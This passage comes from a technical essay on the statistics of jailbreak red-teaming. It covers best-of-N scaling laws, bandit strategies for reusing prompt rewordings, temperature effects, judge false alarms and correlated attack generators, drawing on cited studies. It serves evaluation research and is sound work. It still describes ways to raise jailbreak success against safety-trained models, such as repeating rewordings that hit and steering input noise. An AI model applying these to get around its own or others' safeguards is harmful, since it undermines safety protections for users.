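∫ *C* *q*^(*b* − 1) e^(−*qN*) d*q* = *C* Γ(*b*) *N*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the reverse under mild conditions, so a true power law implies a density of this form. Their explanation accounts for an exception as well. On Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than any power law, and in that run every request broke within the sampling budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve down.

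The exponent *b* and the tail exponent in the regret formulas describe opposite ends of different distributions, although they look similar. A red team can't use *b* from a published success curve to choose a bandit rule, because *b* measures how common very hard requests are, while regret depends on how common the very best rewordings are.

Schaeffer and colleagues could fit the measured rates well only with distributions across requests that stop far below 1, often at a maximum of about 0.1 or 0.01. That maximum applies to a request's average rate, so a single rewording of the request can still succeed more often.

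### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that *q* follows a Beta distribution across requests, with density proportional to *q*^(*u* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*v* − 1). The first parameter, *u*, sets the density near zero and is therefore also the power-law exponent. Their method works as follows:

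1. Try each request *n* times and count the hits.
2. Find the *u* and *v* that make these counts most likely.
3. Take the share of requests still unbroken after *n* tries and multiply it by (*n*/*N*)^*u* to predict the share unbroken after *N*.

For random spelling changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, *u* is 0.37. Ten times as many tries should therefore reduce the number of unbroken requests to 43% of what it was.

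They tested this on 12 combinations of three attack methods, two targets and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which assumes each request's true hit rate equals its observed rate, had a mean error of 12.04 points. Its error is larger because it assumes that a request with no hits in 100 tries will never produce one. A request with a true hit rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no hits in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

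The shape of the distribution can change which attack looks stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker model trained to write misleading additions to a request did better than random spelling changes on a single try, but the spelling changes overtook it at 15 tries. The trained attacker had a *u* of only 0.16. It succeeded easily on many requests, but more tries hardly reduced the large group on which it failed.

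The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the results in the other three to too many requests with hit rates near 0 or 1. They also give a version in which a fixed share of requests can never be broken, so success levels off below 100%. With a limited number of tries, such requests are hard to distinguish from ones that break once in a million tries.

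If the tester doesn't mind which request the model fails on, the requests can serve as arms, and the distribution of *q* becomes the relevant *F*. By a rough calculation from the Beta fits for spelling changes, the easiest of 159 requests has about six times the average hit rate on GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The ratio is about the same for Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. A tester who only wants a high hit count could find an easy request and keep using it, but would learn little about the hard ones.

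### Why the power law bends

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success can rise much faster than a power law when an attack adds specially optimised text to each request. They proved that the result depends on the lowest hit rate of any request, *q*_min. For large *N*, the share still unbroken is about

constant × *N*^(−*ν*) × (1 − *q*_min)^*N*,

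where *ν* measures how rare requests near that minimum are. If the minimum is zero, only the power law remains. If it is 1%, the last factor cuts the unbroken share by a further factor of about 23,000 after 1,000 tries. If it is 0.01%, the same number of tries cuts it by only 10%, and the curve still looks like a power law. In their experiments, a small Llama model departed clearly from the power law under attack, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it.

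*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the exponential part. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, with the lowest hit rate, *q*_min. Once the number of tries is well above 1/*q*_min, this request makes up nearly all of the unbroken share, so the curve becomes exponential. A longer list would usually contain a harder request, so the curve would become exponential later. Biroli tested this on random subsets of a list of 400 requests, and the exponential part did start later in the larger ones.

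For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the full list, it started at about 110 tries. Even this minimum rate came mostly from the judge's mistakes, since a human check of its flags on the 20 hardest requests found nearly all of them wrong.

This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't settle what happened in Halder and colleagues' experiments, because Biroli used random noise rather than optimised text. The contrast between Halder and colleagues' strong and weak targets fits both explanations. The hardest request has a lower hit rate on a stronger target, so the exponential part would start later even if it came entirely from the finite list.

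Biroli also disputes that the earlier part of the curve is a power law. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. No single request made up more than half of the unbroken share in this range, so the hardest request can't explain the rise. Biroli models the logarithm of *q* as roughly normally distributed across requests. Under this model, extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps growing.

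With both models fitted to the first 100 tries and tested on up to 10,000, Biroli's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Those from the Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.6 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B model. Feng and colleagues' small errors are consistent with this, because a small error in the success rate can be a large error in the unbroken share. For GPT-4.1-mini and spelling changes, they predicted a success rate of 89.4% when the true rate was 92.6%. That is a difference of only 3.2 points, but they predicted 1.4 times too many unbroken requests. Their predictions of success were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, as a rising exponent would cause. Hughes and colleagues also predicted too little success for the targets that proved easiest to break.

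Either model is probably good enough for extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000. Over longer ranges, a fixed exponent is likely to make the target look safer than it is.

### How much rewordings of one request differ

A tester has to send the same rewording more than once to learn about the bandit's *F*. Biroli did this for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The largest experiments, on the two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, each used 400 AdvBench requests, 100 rewordings of each request and 300 answers to each rewording, for a total of 12 million answers per model. The experiments on the other three models used 100 requests, 40 rewordings of each and 20 or 32 answers to each rewording.

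Biroli made the "rewordings" in these experiments by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, leaving the text unchanged. For the models with safety training, Biroli set the noise strength so that a typical request had a hit rate of 1% to 5%.

In Biroli's model, each request has a fixed barrier against harmful answers, and each rewording adds a random barrier on top. The hit rate is e^(−total barrier), so it is highest when the random part is zero. If the random part has an exponential distribution with rate *a*, the share of rewordings with a hit rate of at most *p* is

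*F*(*p*) = (*p*/p*)^*a*, for *p* between 0 and the top rate p*.

The density is therefore a power of *p* that stops at p*. When *a* is 1, this is the familiar uniform distribution. When *a* is below 1, most rewordings have hit rates near zero, and when it is well above 1, most are close to the top. The average hit rate is p* × *a*/(*a* + 1), so the top rate divided by the average is

1 + 1/*a*.

This ratio limits how much repetition can help. A tester who uses a new rewording for every query gets the average rate, and no rule can do better on average than using the best rewording from the start.

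For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a request with the median value of each parameter has *a* = 0.41, a top rate of about 0.16, and an average hit rate of 0.047. With 1,000 queries, trying a new rewording each time gives 47 hits on average, while a tester who knew the best rewording would get 164, about 3.5 times as many. Keeping the first rewording that hits gives about 95, because a rewording that has hit once has an expected hit rate of 0.096. This simple rule gets about twice as many hits as new rewordings do, and more than half as many as a perfect bandit rule could.

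The same calculation for all five models, again at the median parameters, gives the following:

| Model | Top rate | Average rate | Top ÷ average | Expected rate after one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.069 | 0.049 | 1.4 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.047 | 3.5 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.076 | 8.2 | 0.33 |
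| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.013 | 9.1 | 0.062 |

Gemma and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct have almost the same average hit rate, but choosing among rewordings is nearly pointless on Gemma, so the average rate alone does not show whether choosing helps.

Individual requests can also differ greatly from the median. About two thirds of requests have a ratio between 2.5 and 5 on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but on Llama 3.1 8B the range for the same share is from about 2 to over 40. For a given top rate, a smaller *a* means a lower average and a higher ratio, so repetition tends to help most on requests that rarely fail.

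The differences in hit rate between rewordings of the same request are partly systematic. Biroli trained a linear predictor on the model's internal state just before it began to answer. On requests left out of the training, the predictor explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the hit rate between rewordings of the same request.

### Dividing queries between new rewordings and repeats

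Biroli could choose both how many rewordings to use and how many answers to draw from each, and so could also measure how much reusing a rewording lowers the chance of getting at least one hit. A fitted distribution for a typical request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct implies that 100 new rewordings give at least one hit 99% of the time. Drawing 100 answers from a single rewording gives at least one hit only 66% of the time, because many rewordings have hit rates near zero.

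The first few repeats lose much less. As long as the number of answers per rewording stays well below 1/p*, which is about 6 here, an extra answer helps nearly as much as an extra rewording. This matters when repeats take less compute, as they often do because the target can reuse its processing of a prompt for further answers. If processing a prompt takes as much compute as generating one answer, Biroli calculates that about four answers per rewording are best. If it takes four times as much, the best number is about nine. If it takes less than about a twentieth as much, one answer per rewording is best.

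These numbers come from a distribution fitted to measurements, unlike the earlier invented example, in which two or three tries per prompt were best.

### The top rate is an estimate

Nobody has observed a sharp end to the distribution at 0.16. The highest of 100 noisy measurements is a poor guide to where a distribution ends, so Biroli fitted a Beta distribution to each request's rewordings and calculated the top rate from its parameters. This Beta distribution has no sharp end below 1. Feng and colleagues used a separate Beta distribution to describe differences between requests.

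For a typical request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the parameters are about 0.41 and 8. Under this distribution, about 7% of rewordings have hit rates above 0.16. The best of 100 rewordings has an expected hit rate of about 0.37, more than seven times the average. The gain from knowing the best rewording could therefore be about twice the 3.5 given by the sharp version.

One of Biroli's experiments suggests that better rewordings exist. For 30 requests, Biroli moved the noise in the direction that the linear predictor associated with more hits, while keeping its overall strength the same. The average hit rate rose from 5.6% to 38% for the largest move, while an equally large move in a random direction changed almost nothing. Random noise could land in the same place, but so rarely that a tester who only samples at random would probably never find these rewordings. That tester's practical top rate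 is the best one among the rewordings the budget allows.

The two versions also give very different regret bounds. If the distribution stops sharply at 0.16, its tail exponent is 1, and regret grows roughly like the square root of the budget. With the Beta distribution, the top rate is formally 1 and the tail exponent is 8, so regret grows at least like *n*^(8/9), almost in proportion to the budget. Regret grows this fast because it is measured against a rewording that always works, although only about one rewording in 700 million would have a hit rate above 0.9. At realistic budgets, the ratio of a good rewording's hit rate to an average one's is more useful than either growth rate.

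### Other kinds of noise and a stricter judge

Biroli repeated parts of the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with weaker noise, with the spelling changes from Hughes and colleagues, and with a stricter judge. The formula gives these values for a request with median parameters:

| Rewordings and judge | Top rate | Average rate | Top ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main noise level, main judge | 0.16 | 0.047 | 3.5 |
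| Weaker noise, main judge | 0.072 | 0.007 | 10 |
| Spelling changes, main judge | 0.099 | 0.015 | 6.7 |
| Main noise level, stricter judge | 0.009 | 0.0015 | 6.1 |

The ratio changes by a factor of three even though the target stays the same. Like the hit rates, it depends on the combination of generator, target and judge. The distribution kept the same general shape in all these cases, but Biroli did not test rewordings that change the meaning of a request or rewordings written by another language model, which are the kinds most automated red teams use.

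Changing the judge has the largest effect on the top rate, which drops from 16% with the main judge to 0.9% with a stricter one on the same answers. In a blind check, a human agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. With a top rate of 0.9%, a tester who repeats a rewording that has already hit needs almost 1,000 queries to gain one extra hit on average, compared with about 40 at the main judge's rates.

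Judge errors can also make a rewording look more successful than it is. In about 1% of the rewordings of the 30 requests, the model entered an unusual internal state. The main judge flagged 65% of its answers in that state, while the stricter judge flagged 0.4%. A rule that selects the rewording with the most hits would tend to choose one of these.

### Signs of larger differences on stronger models

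Hughes and colleagues tested models that were among the strongest in 2024. They took rewordings that had produced a hit and sent each one 100 more times. On average, these rewordings hit again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a ratio as low as 3.5. On the Gemini models, over 70% of the requests that broke needed more than 100 tries, so most of them probably have average hit rates of about 1% or less. If a rewording that broke such a request hits again 15% of the time, repeating it succeeds at least 15 times as often as trying a new one. But the 15% is an average over requests, and a few easy requests with very reliable rewordings could account for much of it, so the ratio for a typical hard request could be lower.

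They also compared new rewordings with repeats of the original request. With 500 tries per request, new rewordings succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeats did on the leading models. Part of this advantage would appear with any fixed prompt, since repeating one arm is a poor way to get a first success. The original wording may also be worse than the average rewording, because safety training is most likely to have covered it.

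The randomness of the target's answers also matters. Developers can adjust it with a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Hughes and colleagues found that at temperature 0, rewordings that had worked once tended either to keep working or to stop working altogether. If every rewording of a request either always worked or never did, the top rate would be 100%, and a request with an average rate of 1% would have a top-to-average ratio of 100.

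In Biroli's model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves *a* and raises the ratio on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 3.5 to about 5.9. Biroli tested temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Biroli's model probably fails at temperatures close to zero, where it would still predict a top rate of 0.16.

A red team can make a similar check on its own target with little effort. It sends each rewording of a request once, repeats every rewording that hits, and divides the hit rate of the repeats by the hit rate of the first tries. This ratio estimates how much a tester gains by keeping the first rewording that hits. It would be about 2 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the median parameters and about 1.1 for Gemma 2. The team has to calculate the ratio separately for each request, because pooling requests would count differences in their difficulty as differences between rewordings.

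## Whether repeated tries of one prompt are independent coin flips

Like every rule so far, checking a prompt by repeating it assumes that each query has the same probability of a hit, whatever happened before. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) make the same assumption in *The Great Pretender* when they calculate how often an attack succeeds many times in a row. The assumption is reasonable if the target and the judge stay fixed, the target picks its words at random, and every query starts a new conversation.

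A tester can check part of this by comparing results from different times. Suppose a prompt hits 30 times in 100 queries on Monday and 12 times in 100 on Tuesday. A coin with a fixed rate would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 such comparisons, so the hit rate has probably changed. The tester can also compare the hit rate right after a hit with the rate right after a miss. If the tries are independent, the two should be about equal.

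### Targets that always give the same answer

If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the judge always gives that answer the same verdict, every prompt has a hit rate of 0 or 1. One query shows which, so there is no reason to repeat a prompt rather than replace it.

The square-root bound doesn't apply here. If 1% of prompts work every time and the rest never do, the tester misses 99 times on average before finding one that works, then repeats it without missing again. That average is the same whether the budget is 1,000 queries or a million. If hit rates were uniform between 0 and 1, the minimum average number of misses would rise from about 45 at the smaller budget to about 1,414 at the larger.

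Setting the temperature to 0 should make repeated tries of a prompt give the same result, and it nearly does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority label of the five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one label at temperature 0. Some of these differences were only between a refusal and a hedged answer, which Larsen labelled separately.

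The wording varies much more than the labels. At temperature 0, all five answers were identical for 73% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B but only 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Monteuuis and colleagues found the same variation in commercial models when they sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main cause is other users' traffic. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the results vary because the batch size does, according to Thinking Machines Lab (quoted by Willison, 2025) and *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change the model's choice when two words are almost tied (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Even a request processed alone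 can be affected if the server reuses stored calculations from the start of an earlier prompt, because this changes how much text the model processes at once (*Same Request, Different Answer*, 2026).

The remaining randomness at temperature 0 therefore comes from conditions that the tester doesn't see or control. Queries sent close together may share these conditions and give similar results.

### Copies that look like repeated evidence

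Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that the hundred draws per request in one of their own experiments were copies of a single attempt, and they recommend checking the share of distinct responses. A low share suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same standard refusal every time. A high share is only weak evidence that the tries are independent, because answers can differ in wording and still get the same label. On Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, Larsen's five answers per request differed in wording for 82% of requests but in label for only 9%.

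Copied answers cause the most error in rules that wait for a long run of hits. If hit rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected miss rate after 100 straight hits is normally about 1%. If all 100 are copies of one answer, the tester has seen only one independent hit, and the expected miss rate is 33%. A service that stores complete answers and returns them for identical requests would produce such copies at any temperature.

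Partial copying raises the bound. Suppose queries go out in groups of ten that share one outcome, and the tester sees the results only after each group. A budget of 10,000 queries is then equivalent to 1,000 queries that each count ten times. The minimum number of misses rises from 141 to 447, a factor of √10.

### Hit rates that change during the test

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, left commercial models out of their experiments partly because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give different outputs over time and provides a "fingerprint" field that helps users track such changes. A tester who records this field can tell when old results may be out of date.

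In the worst case, an update gives every prompt a new, unrelated hit rate, and the search has to start again. Three evenly spaced updates would split 10,000 queries into four searches of 2,500. In the uniform case, each search has a minimum of about 71 misses, which brings the total to 283, compared with 141 without updates. Most updates probably add fewer misses than this, since many prompts will work about as well as before.

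A developer can also patch a single prompt. In their 2024 follow-up on arms that lose value, Kim and colleagues derive separate lower bounds for gradual and abrupt declines. When the decline is abrupt, some loss is unavoidable because the tester must use the prompt at least once more to discover that it has stopped working. Their arms decline only when used, so their model is a better fit for a provider that reacts to suspicious queries than for one that releases patches on a schedule.

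Providers may also block the tester. Schwinn and colleagues found that submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If every query has the same small chance of ending the test, the effect is the same as discounting later rewards, as Russo and Van Roy do. If hits make suspension more likely, the bandit model no longer fits, because using a good prompt shortens the test.

A silent block is harder to handle. Every prompt starts to miss at once, and a tester who drops prompts after one miss will throw away good ones. Resending a reliable prompt from time to time can reveal the block. If a prompt normally hits 90% of the time, three misses in a row would happen by chance only one time in 1,000.

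### Earlier answers in the same conversation

If the tester repeats a prompt within one conversation, the target's earlier answers become part of its input, so the second query is no longer the same arm. Suppose a prompt hits 90% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time after a miss. In the long run it hits on half of all queries, like a fair coin. But its chance of ten hits in a row is 19%, compared with 0.1% for a fair coin, so a tester who waits for long runs would greatly overrate it. The 90% prompt also takes more queries to measure, since 900 of them estimate its long-run rate about as precisely as 100 independent ones would.

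Starting a new conversation for every query removes this dependence. For attacks that need several messages, the tester can treat a whole conversation as one pull. At ten messages per conversation, a budget of 10,000 messages allows 1,000 pulls.

### How judge errors enter the hit rate

The tester never sees the target's true failure rate, only how often the judge reports a failure:

observed hit rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

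Suppose the target fails on 0.1% of queries, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless replies. In 10,000 queries, the judge would flag about 110 replies, a hit rate of about 1.1%, but only about 10 of them, or 9%, would be real failures.

These error rates are not pessimistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies, of which one human annotator had labelled 48 as harmful. The table shows four of the judges. Its last column shows what would happen if their error rates stayed the same but only 0.1% of replies were harmful.

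| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Flags that were real | Real flags at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 0.6% |

A judge that seems accurate when failures are fairly common can therefore be almost useless when they are rare. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a small labelled sample and considering results from more than one judge when comparing attacks or models.

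Biroli's blind check confirmed 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. It also covered 96 replies that both judges had passed, of which 3 were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the experiment's 4 million replies, which suggests they missed about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 among all the flagged replies. The 119,000 estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three replies.

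By the same estimates, about 3.7% of all replies were harmful, close to the 4.4% that the main judge flagged. The judge's false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out, so an accurate overall rate is no evidence that individual flagged replies are harmful.

Judges do better when a hit is an event they can observe. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents in which the judge checks the record of the agent's actions for a specific effect. Human auditors agreed with two such judges 94% and 98% of the time. Every disagreement was a false alarm, and half the cases in each sample were flagged, so about 12% and 4% of the flags were wrong.

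### Searching for prompts that fool the judge

If the judge makes errors at the same rate on every prompt, the best prompt still has the highest observed failure rate, but finding it takes many more queries. With a top failure rate of 0.1% and no judge errors, ruling out a prompt with half that rate takes at least 17,000 queries. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the observed rates are 1.10% and 1.05%, and the minimum rises to about 230,000 queries.

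If false-alarm rates vary between prompts, as they did for Biroli's main judge, the search can favor prompts that produce false alarms over those that produce real failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 draws harmless replies that the judge flags 20% of the time, while no prompt has a true failure rate above 0.1%. A tester who looks for the highest observed rate will settle on one of the prompts with many false alarms. Repeating it 10,000 times would give about 2,000 flagged replies, of which at most 10 or so would be real failures. Regret calculated from the flagged replies could still appear very low.

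A tester who needs only one hit per request has a similar problem. If the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate, a target that never fails has a 63% chance of at least one reported hit in 100 tries. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect in experiments with 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's flags that were correct.

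### Scoring the hits again

One remedy is to send every hit to a second judge and keep only those that both judges flag. This requires few extra judgments because hits are few. In the example with 110 hits, if the second judge has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about 11 hits remain, of which 10 are real. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, about 60 hits remain and only 17% are real.

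Biroli's two judges made fairly different mistakes, and the human check confirmed 88% of the replies that both flagged. But requiring both to agree would have discarded about four fifths of the real failures that the main judge found, and it would not have recovered any that the main judge missed.

Schwinn and colleagues found much less encouraging results. Their human labellers saw only replies that one judge had already flagged, as a second judge would. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. For several types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so adding more judges of the same kind may not help.

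Asking the same judge again removes only its random errors. Larsen's judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, and Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, but such a judge can still make the same mistake every time. Ten in a row is also a strict standard, since a reply that the judge correctly flags 95% of the time would meet it only 60% of the time.

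A second check can also apply a different definition of failure. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) split each reply into steps, check the facts by web search, and check whether the steps are in a workable order. On three of four benchmarks, their method rejected 22% to 51% of the replies sampled from earlier "successes". It still accepted 42% of a set of deliberately false answers, compared with 57% to 96% for five other methods. A red team testing whether the target refuses harmful requests should still count a compliant but useless answer as a hit.

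Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 14% of flags are real and the judge's mistakes are independent, a tester needs 20 flagged replies for a 95% chance that at least one is real. On Biroli's 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 flags from the main judge alone were real, so the tester would need about 145.

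## When success rates share a hidden common cause

Berry and colleagues warned that the arms in some applications "may be neither exchangeable nor independent", and they did not analyze the case where the rate distribution *F* is unknown.

For a red team, these two problems are nearly the same. Prompts from one generator share its training and instructions, and they all go to the same target and judge. Any of these can raise or lower every prompt's hit rate at once, without the tester seeing the cause.

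### Exchangeable but not independent

Results are exchangeable if every reordering of them is equally probable. The results of prompts from a generator with fixed settings and fresh random seeds are exchangeable, because the fifth prompt comes from the same process as the five-hundredth. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that the first four results carry no information about the fifth.

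Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, illustrate the difference with two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and another that does so 70% of the time. Somebody picks one at random and flips it forever. The order of the flips doesn't matter, but they aren't independent, because many early heads suggest the 70% coin. In the long run, the share of heads is either 30% or 70%. A fair coin has the same chance of heads on the first flip, but its long-run share is 50%.

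De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence works like the two coins. A hidden draw first picks a distribution, and the items are then drawn independently from it. The original theorem covers yes-or-no results, and later versions cover quantities such as hit rates. For hit rates, the hidden draw picks *F*, so hidden correlation between prompts is the same thing as not knowing *F*.

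The theorem doesn't cover a generator that learns during the test. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model against a target that was also learning. The median success rate rose from about 4% early in training to about 40% at the end, so the order of those attacks matters.

### The same average, twice the chance of finding nothing

If hit rates are independent draws from a known distribution with a mean of 0.001, a tester who sends 1,000 different prompts has a 37% chance of getting no hits.

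Now suppose that all prompts from a generator have the same hit rate *q*, which varies between generators according to a Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution. The average is still 0.001. The chance that *n* prompts all miss is

E[(1 − *q*)^*n*] ≈ (100/(100 + *n*))^0.1.

| Queries | Chance of no hits, independent rates | Chance of no hits, one shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% |
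| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 50% |

The expected number of hits is the same in both columns, but with a shared rate the hits come in clusters. Testers who get at least one hit in 1,000 queries average 4.7 hits if the rate is shared and 1.6 if rates are independent. About 2.4% of generators have a hit rate above 1%, and they produce about 41% of all hits. The median generator hits about six times in a million queries.

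The correlation between the results of any two prompts is only 1/(0.1 + 99.9 + 1), or about 1%, but it still matters because 1,000 queries contain about half a million pairs.

A shared cause either raises the chance of finding nothing or leaves it unchanged. If μ is the average hit rate of the tester's generator, the chance of *n* misses is E[(1 − μ)^*n*], which by Jensen's inequality is at least as high as the chance with independent rates. The average wait for a first hit also gets longer. It is 1,000 queries with independent rates, but infinite in the shared-rate example for a tester who never changes generator, because so many generators have rates close to zero.

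### What happens to the bound and the rules

The lower bound on regret still holds when success rates share a hidden common cause. No rule can beat the bound for a particular distribution of miss rates *F*, even if the tester knows *F*. A tester who doesn't know *F* therefore can't beat the average of the bounds over the possible *F*s. Suppose *F*(*t*), the chance that an arm's miss rate is below *t*, is equally likely to be *t* (the uniform case) or *t*². With 10,000 pulls, the two bounds are about 141 and 669 misses, so any rule must miss at least about 405 times on average.

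The guarantees for the rules do not survive, because each rule relies on a run length or threshold chosen for one *F*. Even with the oracle from the earlier proof, it is expensive to use the uniform case's threshold of 1.41% in the other case, or the other case's 6.7% in the uniform one:

| Threshold | Misses, uniform case | Misses, *t*² case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41% | 141 | about 3,200 |
| 6.7% | about 350 | 669 |

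The strict threshold does so badly in the second case because only one arm in 5,000 meets it, and finding one would on average use nearly the whole budget.

Chan and Hu found a way to set the threshold during the test. With the best threshold, the expected number of misses equals the budget times the threshold. The tester can therefore use the number of misses so far, divided by the budget, as the current threshold. After 50 misses with a budget of 10,000, the threshold is 0.5%. The threshold starts too strict, which makes the tester try many arms, and rises until some arm meets it.

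They calculate that not knowing *F* then adds about 10% to the misses when the tail exponent is 1 and 17% when it is 2, and at most doubles them. In their simulations with 10,000 pulls, average misses rose from 162 to 172 in the uniform case and from 575 to 604 in a case with tail exponent 2.

This works because the tester knows that the top rate is 1, so every miss adds one unit of regret. If the top rate is unknown, many misses could mean either that the tester chose badly or that the generator produces nothing better. This probably explains why the result doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof that Pilliat cites.

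Never repeating a prompt is still the best way to get a first hit from a single generator, because it is best for every possible *F*.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good generator, because regret compares the tester only with the best prompt that generator can write. In the shared-rate example, regret is zero even for the 79% of testers who find nothing in 1,000 queries. A narrow generator causes a similar problem. *Active Attacks* (2025) finds that generators trained with earlier methods settled on prompts from a single hazard category, while its own method reached 6 of 11. A tester using one of the earlier generators could have very low regret and still leave ten categories untested.

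### How similar generated attacks are

Tava's experiment shows how training narrows the range of attacks a generator writes. The attacker was a model with 14 billion parameters, rewarded only for hits. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava used a model that turns text into numbers to measure how much the attacks on each request differed in meaning, then divided this spread by its value before training.

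After 24 updates, the spread in the three runs was 63%, 61% and 63% of its original value, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points. The spread narrowed late, and in two runs it first grew to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value.

OpenAI aimed to keep its attacker model from "collaps[ing] to a single style of attack" and trained it against a varied population of defenders. Another remedy is to reward the generator for differing from a set of earlier attacks. In one comparison in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), this reward produced more varied attacks, which succeeded slightly less often on familiar tasks and more often on new ones. With some other settings, the same reward made training fail completely.

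Some generators produce a wide range of successful attacks. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that attacks AI agents. Its first 500 successes covered all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies.

Varying the wording or topics of attacks doesn't guarantee independent hit rates. Hong and colleagues found that making a generator's output more random barely increased its coverage of the prompts that work. Attacks that look different can still fail for the same reason, so their results are better evidence of independence than their wording or topics.

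### Whether attacks succeed and fail together

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attacker model with three different sets of instructions on the same 100 harmful requests. The attacker could refine its prompt over one, two or three rounds. If the three versions succeeded independently of each other, we could calculate how many requests at least one of them should break:

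| Target and number of rounds | Each version alone | At least one, if independent | At least one, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one round | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

After one round, the successes overlap about as much as independent ones would. After three rounds, about twice as many requests survive all three versions as would be expected if successes were independent, so the versions seem to share some hard requests. With only 100 requests, part of this difference could be due to chance.

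Their second experiment shows a much stronger common cause. The attack teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 combinations of the attack's two adjustable settings on the same 100 requests. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average success rate was 7.1%. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, a combination would have no successes in 100 requests only about 0.06% of the time. But 24 of the 36 combinations had no successes, while the best succeeded on 52% of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 combinations also had no successes, and the best succeeded on 17%.

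A tester who picked one of those 24 combinations could have sent many more requests and still wrongly concluded that the attack doesn't work. The tester can see the settings but has to change them to see their effect.

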